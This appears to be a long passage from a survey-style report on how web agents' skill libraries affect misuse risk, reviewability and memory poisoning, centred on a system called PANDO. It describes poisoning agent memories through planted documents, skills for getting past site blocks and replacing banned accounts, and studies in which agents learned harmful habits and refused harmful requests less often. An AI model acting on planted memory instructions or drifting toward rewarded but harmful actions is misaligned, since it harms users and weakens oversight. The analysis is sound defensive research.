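Functions like this are easy to share because each one is a short text file. By contrast, Zheng and colleagues estimate that one trace in a well-known web dataset is about 0.3 GB, including screenshots and page code.

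### What the weaker model gained

To test whether skills transfer between models, the team gave GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, the functions that GPT-4o had written and left the rest of the agent unchanged. Both models attempted WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted sites such as a shop, a forum and a map.

| Model | Without skills | With GPT-4o's skills | Gain in points | Relative gain |
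|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 29.8% | 7.2 | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.2% | 14.1% | 4.9 | 53% |

The paper's abstract reports a relative gain of up to 54.3% for GPT-4o mini, and its results table lists an average gain of 45%, but the success rates in that table work out to a gain of 53%. GPT-4o mini completed about 40 more tasks with the skills, which still left it well behind GPT-4o without them. The gap between the two models grew from 13.4 to 15.7 percentage points when both had the library, so GPT-4o made better use of the same functions even though its relative gain was smaller.

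Zheng and colleagues found that models often chose the wrong function or gave it the wrong values, and that weaker models struggled more. Someone misusing the skills can avoid the first mistake by choosing the function themselves. The functions are ordinary browser-automation code, so a script could call one thousands of times without a language model.

### Testing matters more than the format

Wang and colleagues compared the tested programs from their system, ASI, with untested text advice, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet on WebArena.

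| Stored skills | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 5.6 |
| Text | 36.3% | 5.9 |
| Programs | 40.4% | 5.0 |

Publishing a tested library as written advice instead of code would be little safer, because the text would still provide most of the benefit. When the researchers rewrote their tested programs as text for the shopping tasks, the agent completed 39.0% of them, compared with 40.1% when it could run the programs. With untested text, it completed 34.8% in the main results and 32.6% in the follow-up comparison. By either figure, testing contributed more than the program format.

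Programs had a larger advantage on long, repetitive jobs, such as adding several products to a cart. Across five sites, agents with programs reached an average of 80.2% of the checkpoints in 15.0 steps. Agents with untested text reached 59.5% in 20.6 steps, and agents without skills reached 41.3% in 24.5 steps. Spam campaigns also involve long, repetitive work, but the researchers tested only harmless tasks.

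### Small models with expert skills

More recent models can gain much more from a library than GPT-4o mini did. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from PANDO's, tested skills based on human expertise, using 87 tasks that agents perform by typing commands. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The table shows five models that used the same agent software.

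| Model | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% |

With skills, MiniMax M2.7 slightly outperformed GLM 5.1 without them, and GLM 5.1 with skills outperformed GPT-5.5 without them. The second result matters more for misuse because GLM 5.1 is an open-weight model, so no provider controls who uses it. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 27.7% of tasks with skills, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 completed 22.0% without them (*SoK*, 2026).

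These comparisons favor the smaller model because they give skills only to that model, although the larger one could use a public library too. When both had skills, GPT-5.5 remained ahead. Releasing a skill library can therefore make cheap or open models good enough for a task without making them the best available.

Users couldn't get the same benefit by asking a model to write the skills first. In three setups with strong models, self-written skills lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points. The models sometimes wrote confident but wrong instructions, and sometimes didn't find their own files when solving the task. SkillWeaver and ASI also store skills written by models, but they build these skills from runs judged successful and test them. An expert-written or tested library is therefore useful to people who didn't build it, and withholding it would deprive them of a real benefit.

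It's unclear how far this carries over to browser agents. *SkillsBench* warns that its results may not transfer to agents that use graphical interfaces.

### When a library adds nothing

A large collection of skills can also be nearly useless. Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four models on programming and data tasks using *SkillCenter*, a public library of 216,938 skills. For each task, they gave the model three skills found by keyword search, three irrelevant skills of similar length, or none. The skills found by keyword search never produced a real gain. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 87% without skills, 83% with the keyword results and 84% with irrelevant skills. The extra text seems to have distracted the model regardless of its content.

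The researchers then wrote 260 small tasks with arbitrary rules, such as a made-up checksum, that a model could learn only from an accompanying skill. The models solved none of the tasks without the skill and 72–100% with it. In another test, models had to answer with specific facts from 18 of the library's research skills. Giving a model the right skill raised its score from zero to between 61% and 78%. When keyword search chose the skills, scores stayed at zero because it covered only titles and returned the wrong ones.

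Sha and colleagues conclude that a skill helped only when the model lacked the knowledge, the library contained it and the search found it. All their models answered in a single attempt, so the results may differ for agents that can explore. The conclusion suggests that a browser routine for an ordinary price filter adds little to a model that can already see the filter on the page, while a routine that records how an unfamiliar system behaves could add much more.

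Weak models may also fail to follow the right skill. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) scored how closely models followed skills on about 1,000 mostly technical tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 88.0 out of 100 and GLM 5.1 scored 85.0, but several cheaper models, including MiniMax M2.7, scored 57–60. In early trials for *WebXSkill*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters couldn't reliably follow its skill format. The small open models that almost never refused in the phone study are well below that size, so they may be among the least able to use a published library.

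### How long a released skill stays useful

Better models can make an old skill library redundant even if the website never changes. On 154 WebArena tasks, GPT-5 completed 59.7% without skills. With SkillWeaver's skills, it completed 37.4% in SkillWeaver's own agent software and 59.7% in *WebXSkill*'s. The skills that had helped GPT-4o gave GPT-5 no overall advantage, even in the better software. WebXSkill's own newer skills raised the score to 69.5%.

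Websites also change. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether agents can learn skills on one version of a site and use them on another. Its 355 tasks cover GitLab (a site for software projects), the shop software Magento and the publishing system WordPress. The two GitLab versions are four years apart, the Magento versions differ by a major redesign, and the WordPress site keeps its content but gets a new visual theme. In some runs, the researchers added a pop-up that the agent had to close before continuing.

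| System that learned the skills | Original site | Changed site | Changed site with pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI (programs) | 53.7% | 41.8% | 15.8% |
| AWM (text advice) | 50.1% | 41.3% | 16.9% |
| WALT (programs) | 46.8% | 41.2% | 19.1% |
| SkillWeaver (programs) | 35.1% | 17.8% | 9.7% |

Broken skills don't explain all of these declines. ASI's agent called a stored skill only about once in every six tasks on the original sites and once in ten on the changed ones, so it mostly used ordinary clicks. The main comparison also has no agent without skills, so it can't show whether the changed sites are simply harder. SkillWeaver's agent called skills more often, about 1.5 times per task on the changed sites. Only 2% of those calls failed with an error, yet its success rate fell by half. Some functions may have finished running without doing what the task needed.

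The pop-up lowered success more than a redesign did, cutting ASI's success rate from 53.7% to 24.4% even on the original sites. A website could use interruptions like this against unwanted agents, but they would also annoy customers and stop harmless agents. Abusers could also adapt. When Chen, Zhou and Li added a component that checks which actions the current page allows, success with an unchanged skill library rose from 26.7% to 33.2% on the original sites with pop-ups. The component made almost no difference on the changed sites without pop-ups.

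Some skills fit new sites better than others. In a small test, Wang and colleagues found that a search program learned on a test shop also worked on Target's website, but a sorting program didn't because it was written for a drop-down menu and Target used a sidebar.

He et al. make skills more portable by storing each field's purpose instead of its exact location. Their system can learn to post on a forum, then use the same pattern to write a review in a shop, treating the review's summary like the post's title. Such a skill may keep working after many redesigns, and it could be as useful to someone posting fake reviews as to an honest customer.

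If each site-specific skill had a 5% chance of breaking in any month, 54% of the library would still work after a year (0.95 to the power of 12) and 29% after two years. The 5% rate is made up, and nobody has measured the rate for real sites. A spammer who uses one routine every day would notice a break and pay to repair it, whereas an occasional user might give up. Breakage therefore gives little protection against a persistent abuser.

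PANDO learned its skills on self-hosted copies of websites that don't change unless someone edits them, so researchers who keep those copies could use its library to repeat the experiment for years. Its site-specific routines would be less useful on live sites, even when first released. Delaying publication would further reduce the risk from these routines, but would reduce the risk from general ones, like posting a message, much less.

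### Sorting six skills

The hypothetical library in this example has six skills, each a readable program of about a dozen lines. The ratings below are judgments of how much each skill adds to what people can already do.

| Skill | Help to ordinary users | Help to abusers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price filter: sets a maximum price and sorts the results | high | low | publish |
| Form filling: enters values in labeled fields and submits them | high, especially for people who find forms difficult | moderate, since capable agents can already do it | publish |
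| Listing collection: copies every search result | moderate, for comparing prices or doing research | moderate, for large-scale copying | publish without sellers' personal details |
| Bulk messaging: sends one text to every seller on a list | low, since few people need to contact many sellers | high | withhold |
| Account creation: registers a new user | low, since most people need one account per site | high, since it replaces banned accounts | withhold |
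| Block recovery: continues after a site stops the agent | low, mainly for users blocked by mistake | high | withhold |

The bulk-messaging skill saves more model calls the more messages it sends. If each message takes five actions, a car buyer who contacts three dealers needs one model call instead of 15, a saving of 14, while a spammer who contacts 3,000 sellers saves 14,999. Zheng and colleagues give a similar task, requesting quotes for several vehicles, as an example of the complex skills that stronger agents should make possible.

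A skill for creating accounts could be even more valuable to an abuser because it weakens a defense that still works against cheap agents. In the earlier cost example, cutting account costs from $1 to 20 cents per attempt would save a PANDO user $13,700 per 10,000 successes, more than the $11,640 in model costs that switching from WALT to PANDO saves. The real saving would probably be smaller, because a program can't supply phone numbers or unblocked addresses.

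SkillWeaver acknowledges some of these risks. On live sites, the exploring agent was instructed not to create accounts or interact with other people, and human reviewers checked every action during the live evaluation. The code was released for research only, under a license with use restrictions. These precautions limit what the agent does while learning, but can't limit how often someone else runs a finished function.

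All six programs are equally readable, so readability can't be the reason to release only three of them. Converting the price filter into an adapter would make it harder to check but no more useful to a spammer. Rewriting the bulk messenger in plain English would make it easier to review and to modify.

Reviewers also have to consider what the published skills can do together. The listing collector can find sellers, and the form filler can send a message to each one. Someone with both could rebuild the withheld bulk messenger by writing a short loop.

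## PANDO's skill library: how an entry is reviewed, disabled and blacklisted

An agent like PANDO keeps learning new skills as it works, so releasing it responsibly takes more than deciding which skills to publish. Li and colleagues say in their release statement that people can review, disable or blacklist every rule and routine. Their paper describes the files and formulas in enough detail to check much of this by hand.

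### Rules, routines and a log

PANDO keeps its skills as text files in one folder. It started the VisualWebArena run with 14 rules and 12 routines.

A rule file has a short header and a paragraph of instructions. The header of the sample rule against repeated clicks contains a name, a trigger (the same action twice in a row), the sites where the rule applies (all of them) and a priority (high). The instructions are for the model to stop, then either change the page address directly or request a new subgoal from the planning model. Rules fired 184 times during the run, and Li and colleagues credit them with keeping 71 tasks from ending in a loop of repeated actions.

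A routine file also contains a program and a record of how well the program has worked. This is the file for the sorting routine from the guitar search:

| Part of the file | Content |
|---|---|
| Where it applies | pages on the classifieds site |
| Keywords for lowest first | cheapest, oldest, smallest, lowest |
| Keywords for highest first | most expensive, newest, largest, highest |
| Record | 47 passes, 3 failures |
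| Program | open the sort menu, select the option, check the sort indicator |
| Required before it runs | a listing page is visible |
| Required afterwards | the first item fits the requested order |

The blacklist is a separate log that lists the name, date, reason and keywords for each routine PANDO has dropped. PANDO only adds to this log.

### Getting into the library

A segment of a successful run can become a routine if it serves a reusable subgoal, its method of locating buttons and menus has worked, and it doesn't match the blacklist. One successful run is enough, and no person has to approve the routine. Li and colleagues don't describe replaying routines to test them before storing them, as Wang and colleagues do with programs.

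PANDO stored a sorting routine for both directions in its library, though it had only tried sorting from lowest to highest. Sorting from highest to lowest later worked in the motorcycle search, and by task 310 the routine had 47 passes and 3 failures.

Both directions share that record, which can hide a problem. If PANDO had sorted from highest to lowest only four times and failed three times, the file would look the same, even though half of the routine would be nearly useless.

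### Choosing a routine for a goal

PANDO gives each skill a confidence score:

confidence = passes / (passes + failures)

The sorting routine scores 47/50, or 0.94. For each subgoal, PANDO selects the skill with the highest confidence among those whose keywords all appear in the subgoal.

The example below compares this method with an embedding lookup, using the goal "list the cheapest guitars first" and a library of three skills. The similarity scores, the skills' keyword lists and every confidence score except the sorting routine's are invented.

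| Skill | Required keywords | All in the goal? | Confidence | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort listings by price | cheapest | yes | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Save the first listing | first | yes | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Set a maximum price | maximum, price | no | 0.97 | 0.84 |

Keyword lookup discards the price-limit skill because the goal contains neither of its keywords, then picks the sorting skill over the saving skill, 0.94 to 0.88. Embedding lookup picks the price-limit skill, which is about the right topic but doesn't sort anything. A reviewer can explain the keyword result by pointing to a word and a number, but no particular word accounts for the 0.03 difference that decided the embedding result, even if the reviewer can read all three skills.

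Suppose the goal is reworded as "list the least expensive guitars first". Without the word "cheapest", the sorting skill no longer matches, and keyword lookup picks the skill that saves the first listing. The embedding scores would probably change little because the meaning is the same. Keyword lookup is therefore easier to explain but more sensitive to wording.

PANDO's choices are also less predictable than the formula suggests, because the planning model may word the same request differently each time. In the guitar example, it wrote the subgoal as a command to sort by ascending price. The keyword "cheapest" appears only in the user's request, so it's unclear which text PANDO searches.

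### Problems a reviewer can find in the matching

A skill with few keywords matches many goals, as the saving skill did. A skill with no keywords would match every goal, because there would be no keyword for a goal to lack. A reviewer can find such skills by sorting the library by number of keywords.

The sample file also conflicts with the formula. The formula requires a goal to contain all of a skill's keywords, but the sorting routine lists "cheapest", "oldest", "smallest" and "lowest" as alternatives, and hardly any goal contains all four. The software presumably accepts any one of them. A reviewer who wants to restrict a skill has to check the selection code, because adding a keyword makes the skill fire less often if PANDO requires every keyword but more often if it accepts any of them.

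The confidence score favors new routines. A routine with one pass and no failures scores 1.0 and outranks the sorting routine with its 47 passes. Li and colleagues call the score "Beta-style", after a standard way of estimating rates, but their formula omits the starting counts that usually go with it. Adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to every record would give the sorting routine 48/52, or 0.92, and the new routine 2/3, or 0.67. In the published version, two new routines that match the same goal tie at 1.0, and PANDO picks one at random. A fixed random seed makes the run repeatable, but nobody can predict the choice from the skill files.

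In an experiment covered by Li's survey, skill selection became less accurate as the library grew. Accuracy was 96–98% with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. The experiment didn't use PANDO's keyword lookup, but in PANDO too, each added skill with a short keyword list is another possible wrong match.

### When PANDO drops a routine

PANDO demotes a skill when it has at least three recorded uses and more than half of them failed. Demotion disables the skill and adds its keywords to the blacklist.

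Li and colleagues illustrate this with a routine that opened dropdown menus with a keyboard shortcut. PANDO learned it on task 41 after one success. Over the next twenty tasks, its record reached three passes and five failures, a 62.5% failure rate, and PANDO dropped it. On task 220, the learning component proposed a similar routine, and the blacklist blocked it without another call to a language model.

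PANDO dropped the routine after its eighth use, but applying the stated rule after every use would have removed it by the seventh. The routine passed only three times in total, so at least four of its first seven uses must have failed. The timing of library updates could explain the delay. PANDO updates its library after each task, so two failures during one task could have taken the record straight from three passes and three failures to three passes and five failures.

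The other sample entry in the blacklist is harder to explain, and may illustrate the format rather than record a result from the run. It describes a routine for switching between desktop windows, which VisualWebArena doesn't require. The routine failed in 71% of 14 uses, or ten failures and four passes. A check after every use would have removed it by the ninth use. If PANDO checked only after each task, at least six of the failures must have come from a single task.

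PANDO takes much longer to demote a routine with a long record of success. The sorting routine has 47 passes and 3 failures, so if a redesign of the classifieds site broke it, it would have to fail 45 times in a row before its failures outnumbered its passes. Until then, PANDO would keep choosing it whenever no better-scoring skill matched. If PANDO counted only the last ten uses, it would remove the routine after six failures. Li describes a system called PSN, which instead reverses a change to its library if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%.

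The pass and failure counts don't show why a routine failed. A pop-up might have covered the menu, or the planning model might have supplied the wrong value. Li's survey mentions EmbodiSkill, which tries to distinguish faulty skills from faulty execution before it rewrites anything. PANDO's formula counts both as failures.

### What the blacklist achieved

PANDO learned 47 routines during the 910 tasks. It demoted 15 of them, and the other 32 were still active at the end. The blacklist then blocked 36 attempts to learn routines similar to the demoted ones.

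Li and colleagues measured the benefit of demotion and the blacklist by adding them to a nearly complete version of PANDO. On 300 tasks, the success rate rose from 56.4% to 57.3%, and token use fell from 153,000 to 147,000 per task. The gain of 0.9 percentage points is about three tasks, which could easily be chance. Even if the two versions differed on only those three tasks, all three would favor the same version by chance one time in four. In another test, which added the parts in a different order, the gain was 1.4 points.

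Another system, AutoRefine, benefited more than PANDO from pruning and merging its skills. According to Li, when researchers turned off both processes, AutoRefine's pass rate on a travel-planning benchmark fell from 35.6% to 31.1%. Its library grew to about 4.5 times the size, and the share of skills in use fell from 71% to 8%. In PANDO, merging and demotion together added 3.4 points to the success rate.

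All of these figures measure usefulness. Li and colleagues don't report whether any of the 15 demoted routines was harmful, or how many of the 36 blocked proposals would have worked. The dropdown entry blocks the keywords "open dropdown" and "select dropdown", which could also describe a better routine that uses the mouse. The entry also doesn't name a site, so a failure on the classifieds site could stop PANDO from learning a similar routine for the shopping site.

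### What the skill files leave out

Readable files can still omit details a reviewer needs. In *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, Wen (2026) searched 878 cybersecurity skill files for four kinds of information that help people understand what a skill does.

| Information in the file | Share of files |
|---|---|
| What the skill needs, such as inputs or tools | 92.1% |
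| What it produces | 63.0% |
| What it doesn't cover | 51.4% |
| An example of a task or result | 19.0% |
| All four | 2.3% |

Wen used software that looks for typical headings and phrases, and didn't check its results against human judgments, so the percentages are approximate. Wen also looked more closely at six skills for analyzing network traffic, and only one file had a concrete example. For the other five, Wen had to open the accompanying code to find details such as the right command or the names of the output fields.

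PANDO's sorting routine meets this standard fairly well. Its file describes where the routine works, what must be true beforehand and what result to expect, but gives no example. The routine's three-step program also calls three other functions, including one that opens the sort menu, and their code is not in the file. A reviewer who reads only the routine has to trust that those functions do what their names suggest. This is risky because most of the leaks found in the credential study came from a skill's instructions and code in combination.

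A reviewer can also find a flaw in the sample rule by reading it. Its trigger is two identical actions in a row, but the condition that the page hasn't changed appears only in the instructions to the model. Someone browsing search results clicks "next page" many times, and the page changes each time. The rule could still fire, and its last sentence forbids a third click without exception. PANDO also uses a report on the state of the page, which may prevent this. If it doesn't, a reviewer can add the condition to the trigger. This would take a minute in a text file, while the same fix to a latent skill might require retraining.

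Neither sample shows which task a skill came from. PANDO separately logs when it admits, merges or demotes a routine and when it uses one, so someone could trace a skill's history with those logs but not with the skill folder alone.

The sample files don't have an on/off switch either, so a reviewer would presumably disable a routine by moving its file out of the folder. Blacklisting the routine might not be enough, because Li and colleagues describe only the learning component as checking the blacklist. PANDO could keep using the routine while the blacklist prevented it from learning a replacement.

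Even a clearly written setting works only if the software enforces it. For example, a field in SKILL.md files lists the tools a skill may use. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, applies this field, but the company's kit for building other agents ignores it. A reviewer who approved a skill because of that limit would be wrong to rely on it in agents built with the kit.

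### Harmful routines that work

PANDO's blacklist removes routines that fail, so a harmful routine that works can stay in the library. A pass means that the agent made progress on its subgoal, so a routine that sends the same advertisement to every seller would earn a pass with each message. After 200 passes and two failures, its confidence would be 0.99, higher than the sorting routine's. A more careful version that asks the user before each message might score lower, because PANDO could count a declined message as a failure.

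PANDO's first author, Li, acknowledged this gap across the field in a July 2026 survey, which concludes that existing methods "verify utility but not maliciousness". Li also warns that judging skills by their usefulness may let harmful ones in before enough evidence accumulates. More evidence wouldn't help in PANDO's case, because its counts never record harm.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what happens when agents learn from success. They wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of earlier actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In a customer-service case, the history linked refunds with happy customers, and the agent began to offer refunds nobody had asked for. In a medical case, reassurance had received good feedback, and the agent told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe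 deeply.

Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the previously rewarded action in more than 60% of cases, even though it harmed the user or the business. The researchers wrote the histories to encourage this choice, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. A model can at least recognize that deep breaths are not enough to treat a gunshot wound, whereas PANDO's formula for choosing a skill compares only keywords and counts.

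These histories were in plain language, and a reviewer could have read every entry without finding anything wrong, because giving one customer a refund is fine. The problem was the pattern across entries, which is harder to see than a bad line in a single file.

Harmless experience can also weaken a model's refusals. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues let a coding agent summarize strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this to 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. Li and colleagues didn't test whether PANDO's growing library has a similar effect on the models it uses.

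Reuse can also spread faulty programs. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how an agent may repeatedly call a flawed early tool in sensitive situations as its collection grows. PANDO would drop such a routine if the flaw made it fail, but not if it finished its task while exposing the user's address.

A person has to make this judgment because it can't be made from the counts, and the readable format makes it easier. Someone who opens the advertising routine will see a loop that sends the same text to a list of sellers, and can remove it the same day. With an adapter, the reviewer would first have to infer from its behavior that it sends these messages.

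Keeping the routine out is harder than removing it. If the reviewer blacklists the keywords "message sellers", the agent could later learn the same procedure under "contact advertisers", which shares no word with the blocked entry. Li and colleagues mention blocking "structurally similar" candidates, so the software may compare more than keywords, but they describe only a keyword comparison. A broader entry such as "message" would catch more variants, but would also stop the agent from learning to answer a buyer's question.

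### Removing a skill and removing an ability

If someone deleted the sorting routine, PANDO could still do the task by going back to choosing each click. Across the whole run, it succeeded on 70.6% of tasks in which a stored skill fired and 50.4% of tasks in which none did. Some of that difference may come from the tasks themselves, since stored skills fit common and perhaps easier requests.

Deleting the bulk-messaging routine would make spam slower and more expensive, but wouldn't prevent it. On average, a subgoal handled by a routine took 3.7 fewer browser actions and 41,000 fewer tokens than a comparable subgoal without one.

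Deleting a rule can make an agent less restrained. PANDO's published sample rule only prevents wasted clicks, but a team could also write one that requires the agent to stop when a site blocks it. Because the rules are readable, someone who wanted the agent to get past blocks could easily find that rule's file and delete it.

*Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) recommends putting any restriction that must always hold in a hook, which is code that the agent's software runs automatically at a fixed point, such as before every action. The model may interpret a skill or fail to follow it, so skills are suitable for procedures that call for judgment.

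For example, a hook could count outgoing messages and stop the agent after ten in a day. This would stop both the bulk-messaging routine and an agent that typed each message separately. The hook has to check the actions sent to the browser, not the model's replies, because a routine doesn't call the model for each action. Anyone who runs the code can remove the hook, just as they can remove the checks in Ai2's demo.

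| What the team does | Bulk messaging by routine | Bulk messaging by single clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the routine | stops until the agent relearns it | continues |
| Deletes and blacklists it | stops unless the agent relearns it under other keywords | continues |
| Adds a hook with a limit of ten messages | stops after ten | stops after ten |

### Time to review and a missing experiment

PANDO's finished library is small enough for one person to read. It would contain 44 routines and 14 rules if none of the starting skills had been dropped. At an assumed five minutes per file, a review would take just under five hours, plus the time to read the functions that the routines call.

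Reviewing each routine before PANDO uses it would be more demanding. A single copy of PANDO learned about one routine an hour. If the 16 parallel copies learned the same total number in their 3.1 hours, a reviewer would have had to approve a new routine every four minutes, and any delay would have reduced the speed advantage. PANDO doesn't hold routines for approval, but a team could add a step that admits sorting and filtering routines automatically and holds back only those that send, buy or delete something.

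Li and colleagues assume the stream of tasks is trustworthy. The only danger they mention from a hostile stream is that its task order could make early learning less efficient. They don't consider that someone might use tasks or web pages to teach the agent a harmful routine, although attackers can plant entries in other kinds of agent memory.

Li and colleagues also ran no experiment on auditing. Nobody gave reviewers PANDO's library, or the "opaque vector store" in the comparison, and measured how many bad entries they found, how long they took or how many good entries they rejected. PANDO's developers call Wang and colleagues' system its most direct precedent, but that system isn't opaque. Wang and colleagues say it stores Python programs and finds them by embedding, so people can read its skills too.

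A fair test would separate the effect of readable text from the effect of the lookup method. Researchers could hide the same ten harmful routines in three versions of one library: readable files with keyword lookup, the same files with embedding lookup, and adapters with no text. Reviewers would then look for the harmful routines and predict which skill the agent would choose for new goals. They should find harmful routines about equally well in the first two versions, since the text is identical. Keyword lookup might make the agent's choices easier to predict, provided the reviewers also knew how the planning model would word the goals.

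## Poisoned agent memories: what is hard to audit in a vector store

An attacker can add an entry to an agent's memory without direct access to that memory. Many agents save notes from the web pages, documents and emails they read, so someone who controls one of those sources can try to get a false note saved. Researchers call this memory poisoning and have tested it on several kinds of vector store. None of the experiments had people audit a store, so they are only indirect evidence about the claim for PANDO's library.

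### Three kinds of "opaque" storage

The phrase "opaque vector store of latent tools" could describe three different things. The most common is a store of readable text that uses embeddings only for searching. Mem0, one of the memory systems that Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested in *MemoryDojo* (2026), extracts facts from each session and saves them as text, so anyone with access to the database can read them all. It searches for them by combining embeddings with word matching.

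A store can also hold embeddings without their text. FAISS, the search library that Gowda used in *MEMSAD* (2026), builds an index of vectors and ID numbers, while other software keeps the matching text. An agent can't do much with the index alone, because a language model can't follow an instruction stored only as a search vector. An index without text is more likely to occur when a team publishes the index but withholds the text to protect someone's privacy.

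Latent skills are different again because their numbers directly change what the model does. *LatentSkill* and *Skill-to-LoRA* both store skills as adapters. *Skill-to-LoRA*, tested with 21 skills on 210 tasks, keeps a short readable description of each skill so that the system can choose among them. A reviewer can't tell from the description alone whether it matches what the adapter does.

| What the store holds | Reading an entry | Predicting its use | Removing it |
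|---|---|---|---|
| Text found by embedding | easy | hard, because small changes in similarity decide which entry comes up | delete the row |
| Embeddings without text | partial, by reconstructing the text | possible only by running test searches | delete the row |
| Adapters | very limited | choice may be exact, but the effect shows only when the model runs | detach the adapter |

Deleting a row from a vector store is as easy as deleting a file. Adapters are nearly as easy to remove unless they have been combined. *LatentSkill* can add several adapters together, and someone who receives only the sum can't remove one skill from it.

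Using embeddings for search therefore makes it harder for a reviewer to predict which entry the agent will use, but the reviewer can still read and delete entries.

### Recovering text from embeddings

People can often recover a memory's text from its embedding, so publishing embeddings instead of text may not anonymize the memory. This recovery is called embedding inversion, and its simplest form is guessing the text.

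Suppose a team publishes the embedding of the note "Mara belongs to the diabetes society" and names the embedding model. Someone who suspects that Mara has an illness can write the same sentence with 500 different conditions, embed each version and look for the closest match. In a toy example with two numbers per embedding, the published entry is (0.62, 0.35):

| Guess | Embedding | Distance from the published entry |
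|---|---|---|
| diabetes society | (0.62, 0.35) | 0 |
| asthma society | (0.58, 0.41) | 0.07 |
| epilepsy society | (0.49, 0.30) | 0.14 |

The same model turns the same text into the same numbers, so a correct guess has a distance of practically zero. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, which makes an accidental match very unlikely.

An attacker without a list of guesses can train a model on pairs of texts and embeddings to reconstruct the text behind a published embedding. The model drafts a text, embeds it, compares that embedding with the published one and revises the wording. Swadha and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered training data and prompts from models and embeddings, and point out that a published adapter raises the same question about what it reveals.

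The recovered wording may not be exact. Gowda found that replacing about four or five words of an entry with synonyms changed its similarity to users' requests by only 0.01 to 0.02, so two differently worded notes can have almost the same embedding. But a paraphrase would reveal Mara's illness just as well. Long documents should be harder to recover in full than short notes, because the embedding has the same number of values however long the text is, but private facts often fit in a short note.

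A team should therefore treat an embedding like the text it was computed from. If the text contains private details, the team needs to remove them and then compute a new embedding. Deleting the text but keeping the old embedding isn't enough.

### Auditing an adapter

A reviewer can at least check whether an adapter matches its label. Swadha and colleagues trained software that matched all 37 test adapters to the right documents among 237 candidates. A simpler check, which needs no training, compares the words the weights point to with the words in a document. On 537 new adapters, it distinguished an adapter's own document from the most similar other one fairly reliably. Both checks identify the general skill, so neither would reveal that someone had changed one line of the instructions.

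Reconstructing the whole document is less reliable. Swadha and colleagues recovered 72–93% of the key instructions from adapters they had trained to recite their documents. Their best method recovered only 44% from adapters that *LatentSkill*'s converter had generated, and 39% of the statements it wrote had no support in the original. A reviewer would probably miss a harmful instruction in such an adapter, and might worry about an instruction that the original did not contain.

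Documents recovered from adapters trained only on behavior contained almost none of the instructions and didn't help a model at all. The adapters themselves still provided 47–58% of the benefit of having the original skill in the prompt. A latent skill can thus work reasonably well even when almost none of its instructions can be recovered.

Watching what the adapter does is more promising, but a sensible document written this way doesn't prove that the reviewer has found what the adapter contains. In the household game ALFWorld, an agent that compared a model's play with and without an adapter wrote a skill that raised the model's success rate from 25% to 58%. When the researchers gave the agent an adapter for an unrelated task, the skill it wrote still raised the success rate to 52%. The agent could apparently work out most of the advice from the game itself.

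The adapter mattered more when its behavior was arbitrary. In a task that converted software commands into configuration files, skills written from the real adapter gave exactly the right output 21% of the time, and skills from the wrong adapter never did. This is somewhat encouraging for finding planted instructions, which are often arbitrary too. However, the habits planted in the game adapters appeared in at least 85% of games, whereas an instruction that takes effect only for one rare request might never appear during review.

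Keeping the source text is a much simpler safeguard. *LatentSkill* generates an adapter from a document in a single pass, so a reviewer who has the converter could presumably regenerate the adapter and check that the two match. The reviewer would then know that the text belongs to the adapter, but not how the model will interpret it.

### Ten planted successes

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) tested a data-analysis agent that looks up past successes and imitates them. Its store contained 100 ordinary records and ten planted ones. The planted records recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as marking a data check as passed without doing it, and had labels like "validated" and "safe".

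The researchers then wrote 12 ordinary requests. The agent retrieved 48 records for them, and 23 (47.9%) were planted. Random selection would have returned about four planted records.

The result is less alarming than it looks. Srivastava and He counted which records the agent retrieved but didn't measure whether it followed them. Many of their requests were about the same topics as the planted records, such as anonymizing data or checking its format. The attack also assumes that the agent will run code from a document the attacker supplied, and an attacker who can get the agent to run code may have more direct ways to cause harm.

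All 110 records were readable. A person who opened the planted ones would probably have noticed the advice to skip a check, but the agent used them without review. The experiment therefore shows the danger of unreviewed memories more than that of unreadable ones.

The experiment also can't show whether keyword search is safer, because the agent took the three best matches from a keyword search and the three best from an embedding search, and the paper reports only the combined result. Srivastava and He argue that combining the searches helps an attacker, since a planted record has to rank well in only one of them. None of the other experiments attacked a keyword library like PANDO's either. PANDO's formula could favor a planted routine, because one recorded success gives a routine a perfect confidence score.

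### False memories that wait

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) followed false memories from when an assistant saved them to their effect on a task in a later conversation. The attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read, and plays no part in the later conversation. The document may lead the assistant to save a false statement about the user, such as a preference for one brand or a standing instruction to send copies of finished files to an outside address.

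The researchers tested 500 false preferences, beliefs and personal facts, and 200 false instructions for agents. The table shows the results for the instructions when the assistant managed its own memory. The last two columns show results given that the false memory is in the agent's context.

| Model | Saved the instruction | Acted on it during a related task | Acted on it during an unrelated task |
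|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 80% | 11% |
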